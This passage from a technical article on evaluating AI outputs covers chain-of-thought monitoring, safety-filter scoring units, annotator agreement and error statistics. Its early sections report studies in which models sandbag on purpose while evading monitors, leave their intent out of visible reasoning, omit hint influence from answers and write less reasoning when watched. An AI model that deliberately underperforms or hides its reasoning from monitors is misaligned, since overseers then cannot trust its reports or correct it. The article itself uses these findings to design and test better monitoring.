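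Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor, which may be because a model that reasons for longer puts more of its reasoning into words. If so, shortening a chain of thought afterwards by removing repetition wouldn't necessarily make it harder to monitor.

After a model had answered, the researchers also asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's reply than when they could read only the reply. OpenAI takes this as a sign that models are less forthcoming in what they tell users than in their reasoning. Summaries are also written for users, but they may not leave out the same things, since a different model may write them.

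*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures the gap between reasoning and answers in open-weight models, using questions with misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a hint, the answer did not mention it 55.4% of the time. The figure was over 90% for GPT-OSS-120B and Step-3.5-Flash, partly because some of Step's output was cut short. Only 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement in the answer but none in the reasoning.

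These acknowledgements are the kind of remark a summarizer might drop. If it keeps 70% of them, a researcher will still find more of them by scoring summaries than by scoring answers alone, provided the judge is equally good at both.

### Reasoning in the answer instead of hidden reasoning

A researcher who can't see the hidden reasoning might ask the model to reason step by step in its answer, then score that text instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether this is a fair substitute by comparing both kinds of text from six reasoning models. It finds regular differences in how much the models talk to themselves, check their work, backtrack, or announce the structure of what follows. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two kinds of text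 apart with over 90% accuracy. The differences were larger on harder problems and when the reasoning changed the final answer.

Where a model reasoned also affected how easily its misbehaviour could be caught. In one experiment, models that knew they were being monitored tried to do badly on purpose without getting caught, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its answer and 8% of the time when it reasoned in its hidden thinking. It did better in the answer mainly because it left its intention out of the visible text. The influence of hints was also harder to detect in visible reasoning.

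According to AWS, the interface returns a summary of Claude 4 models' thinking, so some of the "hidden" Claude reasoning in this study may already have been summarized, depending on what access the researchers had. If so, the summarizer's style could explain why classifiers that learned to distinguish hidden from visible reasoning on other models worked poorly on Claude. The result would also be some evidence that monitoring summaries can work, because 8% is a low success rate for an agent whose monitor reads a shortened text.

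Visible reasoning is becoming harder to use. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

### What raw reasoning leaves out

Even raw reasoning can omit something that influenced the model. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, so a perfect judge of the raw text would have missed those cases.

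Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning that it represents the process that actually produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses reasoning text as evidence should test whether it is faithful and report the result. Guan and colleagues argue that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, because a monitor only has to predict what it is meant to detect, such as whether the model will do harm.

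The two positions fit different claims. If an operator wants to stop cheating and the reasoning reveals 80% of it, the reasoning is useful even if it misdescribes how the model found the loophole. But if a researcher claims that a model reached a diagnosis by ruling out two diseases, the text has to be faithful, and a high detection rate on other tasks doesn't show that it is. With a summary, the researcher has to check both that the summary matches the raw reasoning and that the raw reasoning matches what the model did.

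Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute tests for this before developers release their models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

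Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes tests in which OpenAI told models to change their reasoning text. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In some tests, Astra also wrote much less reasoning when it knew that someone was monitoring it.

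Models that can do this on request may not do it in ordinary use. The institute explicitly told models to leave things out in its tests, and 凤凰网科技 notes that this was hard even for recent models to keep up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, described by the Russian business publication Инк, found that models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at getting past monitors in separate tests. The researchers therefore treat such control as an indirect sign of risk.

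A summary can't recover reasoning the model never wrote, so all of these limits apply to summaries too. If models write less in future, summaries will also become somewhat less useful. A judge can read 500 tokens of raw reasoning without help, and a summary of such a short text may leave out the one remark that was the only evidence.

### The same reasoning, raw and summarized

METR's comparison can't separate the effect of the summary from the differences between the agents, and the three views that Guan and colleagues define don't include a summary. The direct test is to give one judge both versions of the same reasoning:

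1. Run an open-weight model that returns its raw reasoning, such as gpt-oss, on tasks where the outcome shows whether it misbehaved. Include plenty of runs in which it behaved well.
2. Have a second model summarize each chain of thought.
3. Give the same judge the raw version and the summary of each run in separate sessions, with identical instructions and the same record of actions. Set a threshold for each version that gives the same false-positive rate.
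4. Ask annotators to mark the telling remarks in the raw reasoning and check which of them survive in the summary.

The last step explains any difference in step 3. If the judge misses remarks that are still in the summaries, a better judge may help, but no judge can find remarks that the summarizer removed. It would also help to test the judge on raw text that a program has cut to the summary's length by deleting random sentences. If the judge does better on the summaries than on these shortened texts, the summarizer is selecting useful material as well as saving space.

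Using the same runs also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the judge catches 78% of 200 bad runs from the raw reasoning and 72% from the summaries. If these were separate sets of runs, the standard error of the difference would be 4.3 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Now suppose they are the same 200 runs, and the judge catches 18 only in the raw version and 6 only in the summary. The standard error is then

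$$\frac{\sqrt{18+6-(18-6)^2/200}}{200} = 0.024$$

or 2.4 points, and the same gap is two and a half standard errors.

Much of the material for this test is public, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from their tests, along with the code for calculating g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The test should include both long plans and brief admissions and score them separately, because an average could hide that a summarizer keeps nearly all of the plans but loses half of the admissions.

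An outsider's summarizer may behave differently from a developer's, however, so the result could not be used to correct published scores for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Correcting them requires the developers' own summaries alongside the raw reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to raw reasoning from some of its models, so such access is possible. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should make access easier for outside researchers and publish four indicators of how well monitoring works. None of the three developers it audited (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) publishes all four. A developer could also run the test internally and publish the two detection rates without releasing any of the reasoning.

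## Choosing a level and testing the choice

The right unit depends on the decision the scores will support, so a designer should identify that decision before choosing a unit.

1. Name the verdict. Write down who will do what with the result and which mistake would be worse. "Stop an answer before the user reads the harmful part" is a verdict. "Measure safety" isn't, because nobody could work out from it what to do with an answer that scores 0.6.
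2. Find the smallest context that settles the typical hard cases. Collect a few dozen pairs of similar texts, one acceptable and one not, from the kind of traffic the scorer will face. Show annotators the disputed sentence alone, then add the sentence before it, the rest of the answer and the conversation. Stop when they can tell nearly all the pairs apart.
3. Choose the unit. It should be the smallest stretch of text that someone will act on, provided the fault fits inside it. Sentence scores are wasted if the operator only ever blocks whole answers and never looks at where the problem was.
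4. Choose the aggregation rule. If one bad passage is enough to condemn an answer, use something close to the maximum. If the verdict is about average quality, use the mean.
5. Obtain labels at the level of the verdict. Labels on smaller units are useful for finding faults, but they can't replace a judgement of the thing being decided.
6. Test the whole system on new texts, with the threshold it will use, and compare it with a system that works one level up or down.

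When the test in step 6 fails, the designer can usually tell which step to revisit. If annotators who see only the scorer's context also get the cases wrong, the context is too small. If the unit scores look right but the verdicts are wrong, the problem is in the aggregation rule. If the unit scores are wrong and people find the same cases easy, the scorer needs replacing or retraining.

### What each level costs to read

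Take an answer of 1,000 tokens in 20 sentences of 50 tokens each. A judge that scores the whole answer reads 1,000 tokens. If it scores every sentence and rereads the answer from the start each time, it reads 50 tokens, then 100, and so on up to 1,000:

$$50\,(1+2+\dots+20) = 50\times 210 = 10{,}500$$

Scoring every token in this way requires reading $1+2+\dots+1{,}000$, or 500,500, tokens. For an answer of $T$ tokens in $k$ equal units, the total read is $T(k+1)/2$ tokens. An answer twice as long has twice as many sentences, so scoring each sentence requires roughly four times as much reading, or 41,000 tokens.

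These totals leave out the instructions and the earlier conversation, which are often longer than the answer. If these add 2,000 tokens to each reading, one reading takes 3,000 tokens and 20 readings take 50,500.

*Caching* avoids most of this rereading by storing the numbers a language model computes for each token so that it can reuse them. A judge with a cache reads only the 50 new tokens at the end of each sentence, or 1,000 tokens across all 20 checks. It still has to produce 20 verdicts, or 1,000 if it scores every token. Caching works only while the start of the prompt stays the same, so the instructions and the conversation have to come before the growing answer.

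Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, measured a similar saving in a filter that searches for forbidden patterns without a language model. When the filter rescanned all the text after every 64 characters, doubling the length of the text roughly quadrupled the running time. When it continued from where it had stopped, doubling the length only doubled the time. At 16,384 characters, rescanning took 97 milliseconds and continuing took 30. Rescanning processed about 128 times as many characters but took only about three times as long, probably because it used faster built-in search code. An operator should therefore time a real system before rejecting a design based only on token counts.

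A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it doesn't need to process the text separately. The *SingProbe Technical Report* measured a delay of less than 0.5% per token, whether the system handled one request at a time or 32. Running the probe on the input as well added about 1–2% to the wait for the first token. Customers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't read its activations, so this option is mostly for operators who run the model themselves.

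The choice of unit also affects how long the user waits. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that checks an answer at the end of each sentence or similar chunk. The paper simulates the delay for an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. A single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, but the user either waits for the complete answer or sees it unchecked. Pausing the model for every check adds 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). SentGuard instead checks each chunk while the model writes the next one, and the user sees only checked text. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk is written, and only the last check adds to the wait, again 36 milliseconds.

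The table compares the levels, with costs for the 1,000-token answer where they apply.

| Level | Catches | Misses | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the point where harm begins, while the model is still writing | omissions, and meanings that later words settle | almost nothing with a probe, 500,500 tokens with a judge that rereads | a false alarm at a technical term |
| Claim | one false detail in a mostly true sentence | omissions, bad structure, wrong emphasis | splitting the answer, then one check per claim | the split drops a condition, and a true statement becomes false |
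| Sentence | a false statement or harmful instruction, with its location | faults that appear only when sentences are read together | 10,500 tokens, or 1,000 with caching | the scorer reads an explanation without the warning before it |
| Paragraph | a conclusion that the evidence beside it doesn't support | which sentence is wrong | 3,000 tokens for five paragraphs, or 1,000 with caching | one error disappears among correct sentences |
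| Reasoning step | a mistake behind a correct final answer | reasoning that the model never wrote down | one reading, or thousands of reruns to find the decisive steps | the scorer penalises a bad idea that the model goes on to reject |
| Whole answer | omissions, contradictions, refusals | where the fault is | 1,000 tokens | the judge overlooks errors in a long text |
| Turn in context | a reply that breaks an earlier promise or instruction | how much earlier turns contributed | the conversation again at each turn, unless cached | all the blame falls on the turn that reveals the pattern |
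| Conversation so far | a harmful goal spread over several requests | which reply was at fault | the conversation again at each turn, unless cached | the score stays high after the conversation turns harmless |

Evaluating claims can take far more computation than their length suggests. Bouchard and colleagues split each answer into about 25 claims and compared each claim with ten other answers, making about 250 comparisons per answer. They left out a method that also split the ten other answers and compared claims with claims, because it would have taken about 6,250.

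### How well annotators agree at each level

People usually agree more about whether an answer contains an error than about where the error is. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two annotators check each of nearly 18,000 answers and summaries against the source texts the models had used and mark any unsupported words. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of marked passages.

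Some of the agreement on whole responses is due to chance. About 43% of the responses contained an error, so two annotators who guessed at that rate would agree 51% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.83, which is still high.

One of their examples suggests why passages are harder. The source said that the best ultrasound pictures come between weeks 24 and 30, and the model wrote "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotation covers that whole phrase, but a careful annotator could have marked only the two numbers. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators commonly mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the smallest wrong piece. In *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of fake news, annotators agreed much more when overlapping passages counted as a match than when the boundaries had to be identical. A scorer that marks only the incorrect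 words can therefore lose marks because it is more precise than the labels.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic questions and answers, shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. Kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error, and the marked passages overlapped by 83%. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the reviewers checked existing annotations instead of starting from unmarked text.

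Annotators agree more closely when they judge small units than when they rate a whole output on a scale. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether 120 long summaries were faithful to their sources. Three annotators either rated each whole summary or gave a yes-or-no verdict on every clause. On a 100-point scale, the annotators' scores for a summary had a standard deviation of 14.0 points with whole-summary ratings and 7.8 with averaged clause verdicts.

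Averaging hides some disagreement, because two annotators who reject the same number of clauses give the summary the same score even if they reject different ones. The clause method still produced more useful scores, because estimates of how well automatic metrics matched human judgement had error bars less than half as wide on the medical summaries (0.15 against 0.35). Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

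The number of categories can matter as much as the size of the unit. *MEMERAG* (2025) asked annotators to sort unsupported sentences into detailed error types and got very low agreement. A shorter list of types raised it only to 0.45 on a coefficient similar to kappa. Agreement improved significantly once annotators had a flow chart and chose a coarse label first (supported, not supported or hard to tell). In *FaithBench* (2024), which labels each summary by its worst passage, agreement fell from 0.68 with two categories to 0.58 with three.

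Comparing agreement between levels also requires the same measure at each level. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports agreement of about 0.5 for marked passages (Krippendorff's alpha) and 0.2 for whole segments (Cohen's kappa) on two sets of translations. This reverses the usual pattern, but the gap may come from the different formulas. Figures for sentences and claims mostly come from separate datasets. *FABLES* (2024), for example, reports that two readers of the same books agreed on 91.3% of claims about them, but kappa was only 0.62 because most of the claims were faithful, which made chance agreement likely.

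A designer can collect error-level and verdict-level labels in one pass. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators mark the errors in a translation and then give it an overall score. Calculating the score from the marks would take less work, but it would treat three errors in a sentence the same as three in a paragraph, and it would count an error twice if it affected two places. Verdict-level labels are also quicker to redo when the rules change. Fang and colleagues point out that a new safety policy means annotating a token-labelled dataset again.

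### A benchmark that tests timing

Ant Group's SingStreamBench is a good example of how to test a scorer that has to act before an answer is complete. It splits each answer into sentences and labels the growing text after each sentence, rather than labelling single tokens. The harm begins with the sentence that changes the label from safe to unsafe. A language model assigned the labels, and people then checked all 210 samples in the main version. A larger version has 2,428 samples.

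The samples belong to six groups, or tiers, which separate several ways of being right for the wrong reason.

| Tier | Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary test question | original answer | basic accuracy |
| 1 | harmful | a refusal | whether the question alone triggers an alarm |
| 2 | original | a safe opening that continues safely | whether the opening triggers an alarm |
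| 3 | original | background or a disclaimer, then harm | whether a harmless start delays detection |
| 4 | original, after some background text | harmful | whether extra text in the question confuses the scorer |
| 5 | one harmful question among harmless ones | safe answers, then a harmful one | both complications together |

Tier 2 is particularly useful because a scorer that has learned to treat certain openings as suspect will do badly on it while doing well on tier 3. An average over ordinary benchmarks would hide this. A weakness of tier 3 is that it attaches generated background text to an existing harmful answer, so the style may change exactly where the harm starts, and a scorer could detect that change instead of the harm.

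Ant Group's team compared its probe with Alibaba's probe, Kelp, which the team rebuilt and trained on the same data. The table gives AUROC for single tokens and for whole answers, where each answer's score is its highest token score.

| Test set | Kelp, answers | SingProbe, answers | Kelp, tokens | SingProbe, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingStreamBench | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.909 | 0.960 |
| Larger version | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.898 | 0.929 |
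| FineHarm | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.919 | 0.948 |

Kelp scores slightly higher than SingProbe on whole answers but much lower on tokens. Its lead on answers is so small that it could easily be chance, at least on the 210 checked samples. The token-level gap can't be seen in answer-level scores. A probe that gave every harmful answer a high score from its first word, and every safe answer a low one, would have a perfect AUROC on answers even if the harm began in the tenth sentence. An operator who checks finished answers could use either probe, while one who wants to stop answers partway through has a good reason to prefer SingProbe. However, the comparison comes from SingProbe's developers, and AUROC doesn't measure how many tokens late an alarm comes.

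Yu and colleagues report a much larger difference of this kind on StreamSafe, their own benchmark. On complete answers, the safety classifier WildGuard and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well, with F1 scores of 95.4 and 95.8. When both checked the text after every sentence, WildGuard flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point and GPT-5.5 flagged 7%.

### Many labels, few independent observations

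Suppose an evaluator labels every sentence in 200 answers of 20 sentences each, which makes 4,000 labels. Like turns from one conversation, sentences from one answer aren't independent. If any two from the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of labels is smaller by a factor known as the *design effect*:

$$1+(20-1)\times 0.3 = 6.7$$

The 4,000 labels therefore carry about as much information as 600 independent ones (4,000 / 6.7). If 90% of the sentences are correct, the 95% margin of error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all 4,000 labels were independent.

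Using more sentences from each answer helps little, because 200 answers can never be worth more than 200 / 0.3, or 667, independent labels. It is much better to spread the same number of labels over more answers. Five sentences from each of 800 answers also make 4,000 labels, but the design effect is only 2.2, so they are worth about 1,800 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example with 400 hand-labelled texts and a correlation of 0.1, where the margin of error is 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with fifty.

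Annotators can skip part of each output. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of the clause labels from each summary, the ranking of the summaries stayed close to the ranking from all the labels (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means the same order).

In practice nobody knows the correlation in advance, and a *clustered standard error* estimates its effect from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for any test whose questions come in groups. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score of sentence $i$ in answer $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall mean and $n$ is the number of sentences, it is approximately

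$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum measures how far an answer as a whole lies above or below average. Take four answers of five sentences with 5, 5, 4 and 2 correct. The mean is 16/20, or 0.8, so a typical answer would have four correct sentences, and the four answers differ from that by +1, +1, 0 and −2. The squares add up to 6, and the clustered standard error is $\sqrt 6/20$, or 0.12. Treating the 20 sentences as independent gives 0.09. If errors were scattered at random, the positive and negative deviations within each answer would mostly cancel and the two figures would be close. (Four answers are enough to illustrate the formula but far too few for a reliable estimate.)

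The correction is often large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one, though on another reading test the clustered error was only 10% larger. The correction is extreme for *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which generates about 45 questions from each maintenance rule for industrial machines. Answers to questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the correction raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered errors from ordinary evaluation results.

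### A live safety filter

Suppose the operator from the cleaning example wants to stop harmful answers while the model is writing them, and will accept stopping at most one harmless answer in 1,000. The typical hard case is an explanation that sounds like an instruction. The sentence before it usually makes clear which it is, but sometimes only the user's question does, so the scorer should read the conversation and the answer so far.

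If the operator runs the model, a probe on its activations can score every token. The operator could act on the highest smoothed score and send doubtful cases to a judge that reads the whole exchange. Delaying the output by one sentence gives the judge time to respond before the user sees the text. An operator without access to activations can score sentences instead, as Yu and colleagues do.

Their scorer caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks. It also flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point, 74 times the rate this operator allows. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because safe answers in such benchmarks are often chosen to look dangerous. The operator would still need a stricter threshold or a second stage.

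The scorer should be trained on unfinished answers as well as complete ones. When Yu and colleagues did this, the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences rose from 61% to 89% on one benchmark. They don't give false-alarm rates for that comparison, so some of the gain may come from flagging more answers overall, including safe ones.

For the test, annotators label each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and mark the first harmful sentence in each unacceptable one. The operator then measures how often the filter stops an answer before the user sees that sentence, and separately counts the times it stops an answer during the harmless opening.

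Checking the false-alarm limit requires many harmless answers. If the filter raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless answers, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Confirming a limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

Answers to prompts written from the same template tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than independent answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same template. The 3,000 answers would then provide as much evidence as about 880 independent ones, and a perfect result would only show that the rate is below roughly 0.34%. The operator should sample ordinary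 traffic instead, and test refusals and harmless chemistry questions as separate groups.

### Comparing two models on factual accuracy

Suppose a museum wants to know which of two models writes more accurate short biographies of painters. The evaluation has to rank the models, and the result isn't urgent, so the checker can read each biography in full alongside a trusted source. Since most errors are single wrong details, the claim is a sensible unit of evaluation.

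The museum should calculate the share of correct claims in each biography and then average those shares across painters. Pooling all the claims would give a biography with 60 claims six times the weight of one with ten. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) notes this effect in its own claim-level results. The museum also needs to measure recall, so that a model can't score well by writing very little.

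Say both models write about the same 300 painters, with 25 claims per biography, and score 82% and 79%. The error bar on the 3-point gap depends heavily on the calculation. Treating the 7,500 claims per model as independent gives a standard error of 0.65 points, so the gap looks overwhelming at 4.6 standard errors. Using one score per biography, with a standard deviation of 20 points, gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2+20^2}{300}} = 1.63$$

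and the gap shrinks to 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance.

This second calculation wastes information, because some painters are obscure and both models do badly on them. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores for each painter and analysing the differences. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2+20^2-2\times 0.5\times 20\times 20}{300}} = 1.15$$

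and the gap is 2.6 standard errors, fairly good evidence that the first model is more accurate.

Painters may also form groups. If one model knows Dutch painters especially well, the differences for 40 Dutch painters are not independent, and the museum should cluster them by country. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this on a test with 14 subjects and about 860 questions per subject. For nine pairs of closely ranked models, the typical correlation between differences in the same subject was only 0.001. With groups that large, the median design effect was still 1.9, and for one pair it was 31.5.

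Standard errors don't account for a checker whose error rate differs between the models. Suppose 85% of both models' claims are true, but the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the first model's true claims and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more complicated sentences. The models then score 80.8% and 76.5%, and the museum sees a gap of about 4 points even though the models are equally accurate.

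Only human labels on claims from both models can reveal this. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims, but the automatic checker agreed with them on only about half. The checker had seemed dependable because it changed only 10–14% of its verdicts when the researchers ran it again. The disagreement came mainly from a defect in the checker's input that was present in every run. The researchers had set a pass mark in advance (70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40), so they couldn't lower the standard afterwards to accept the result.

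The museum could have people check one true claim from each of the 300 biographies each model wrote. The difference between the two rejection rates would have a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to detect a gap of 5 points. If the checker fails, the museum should fix it before adding more painters, since a larger sample would narrow the error bars but not correct the estimate.
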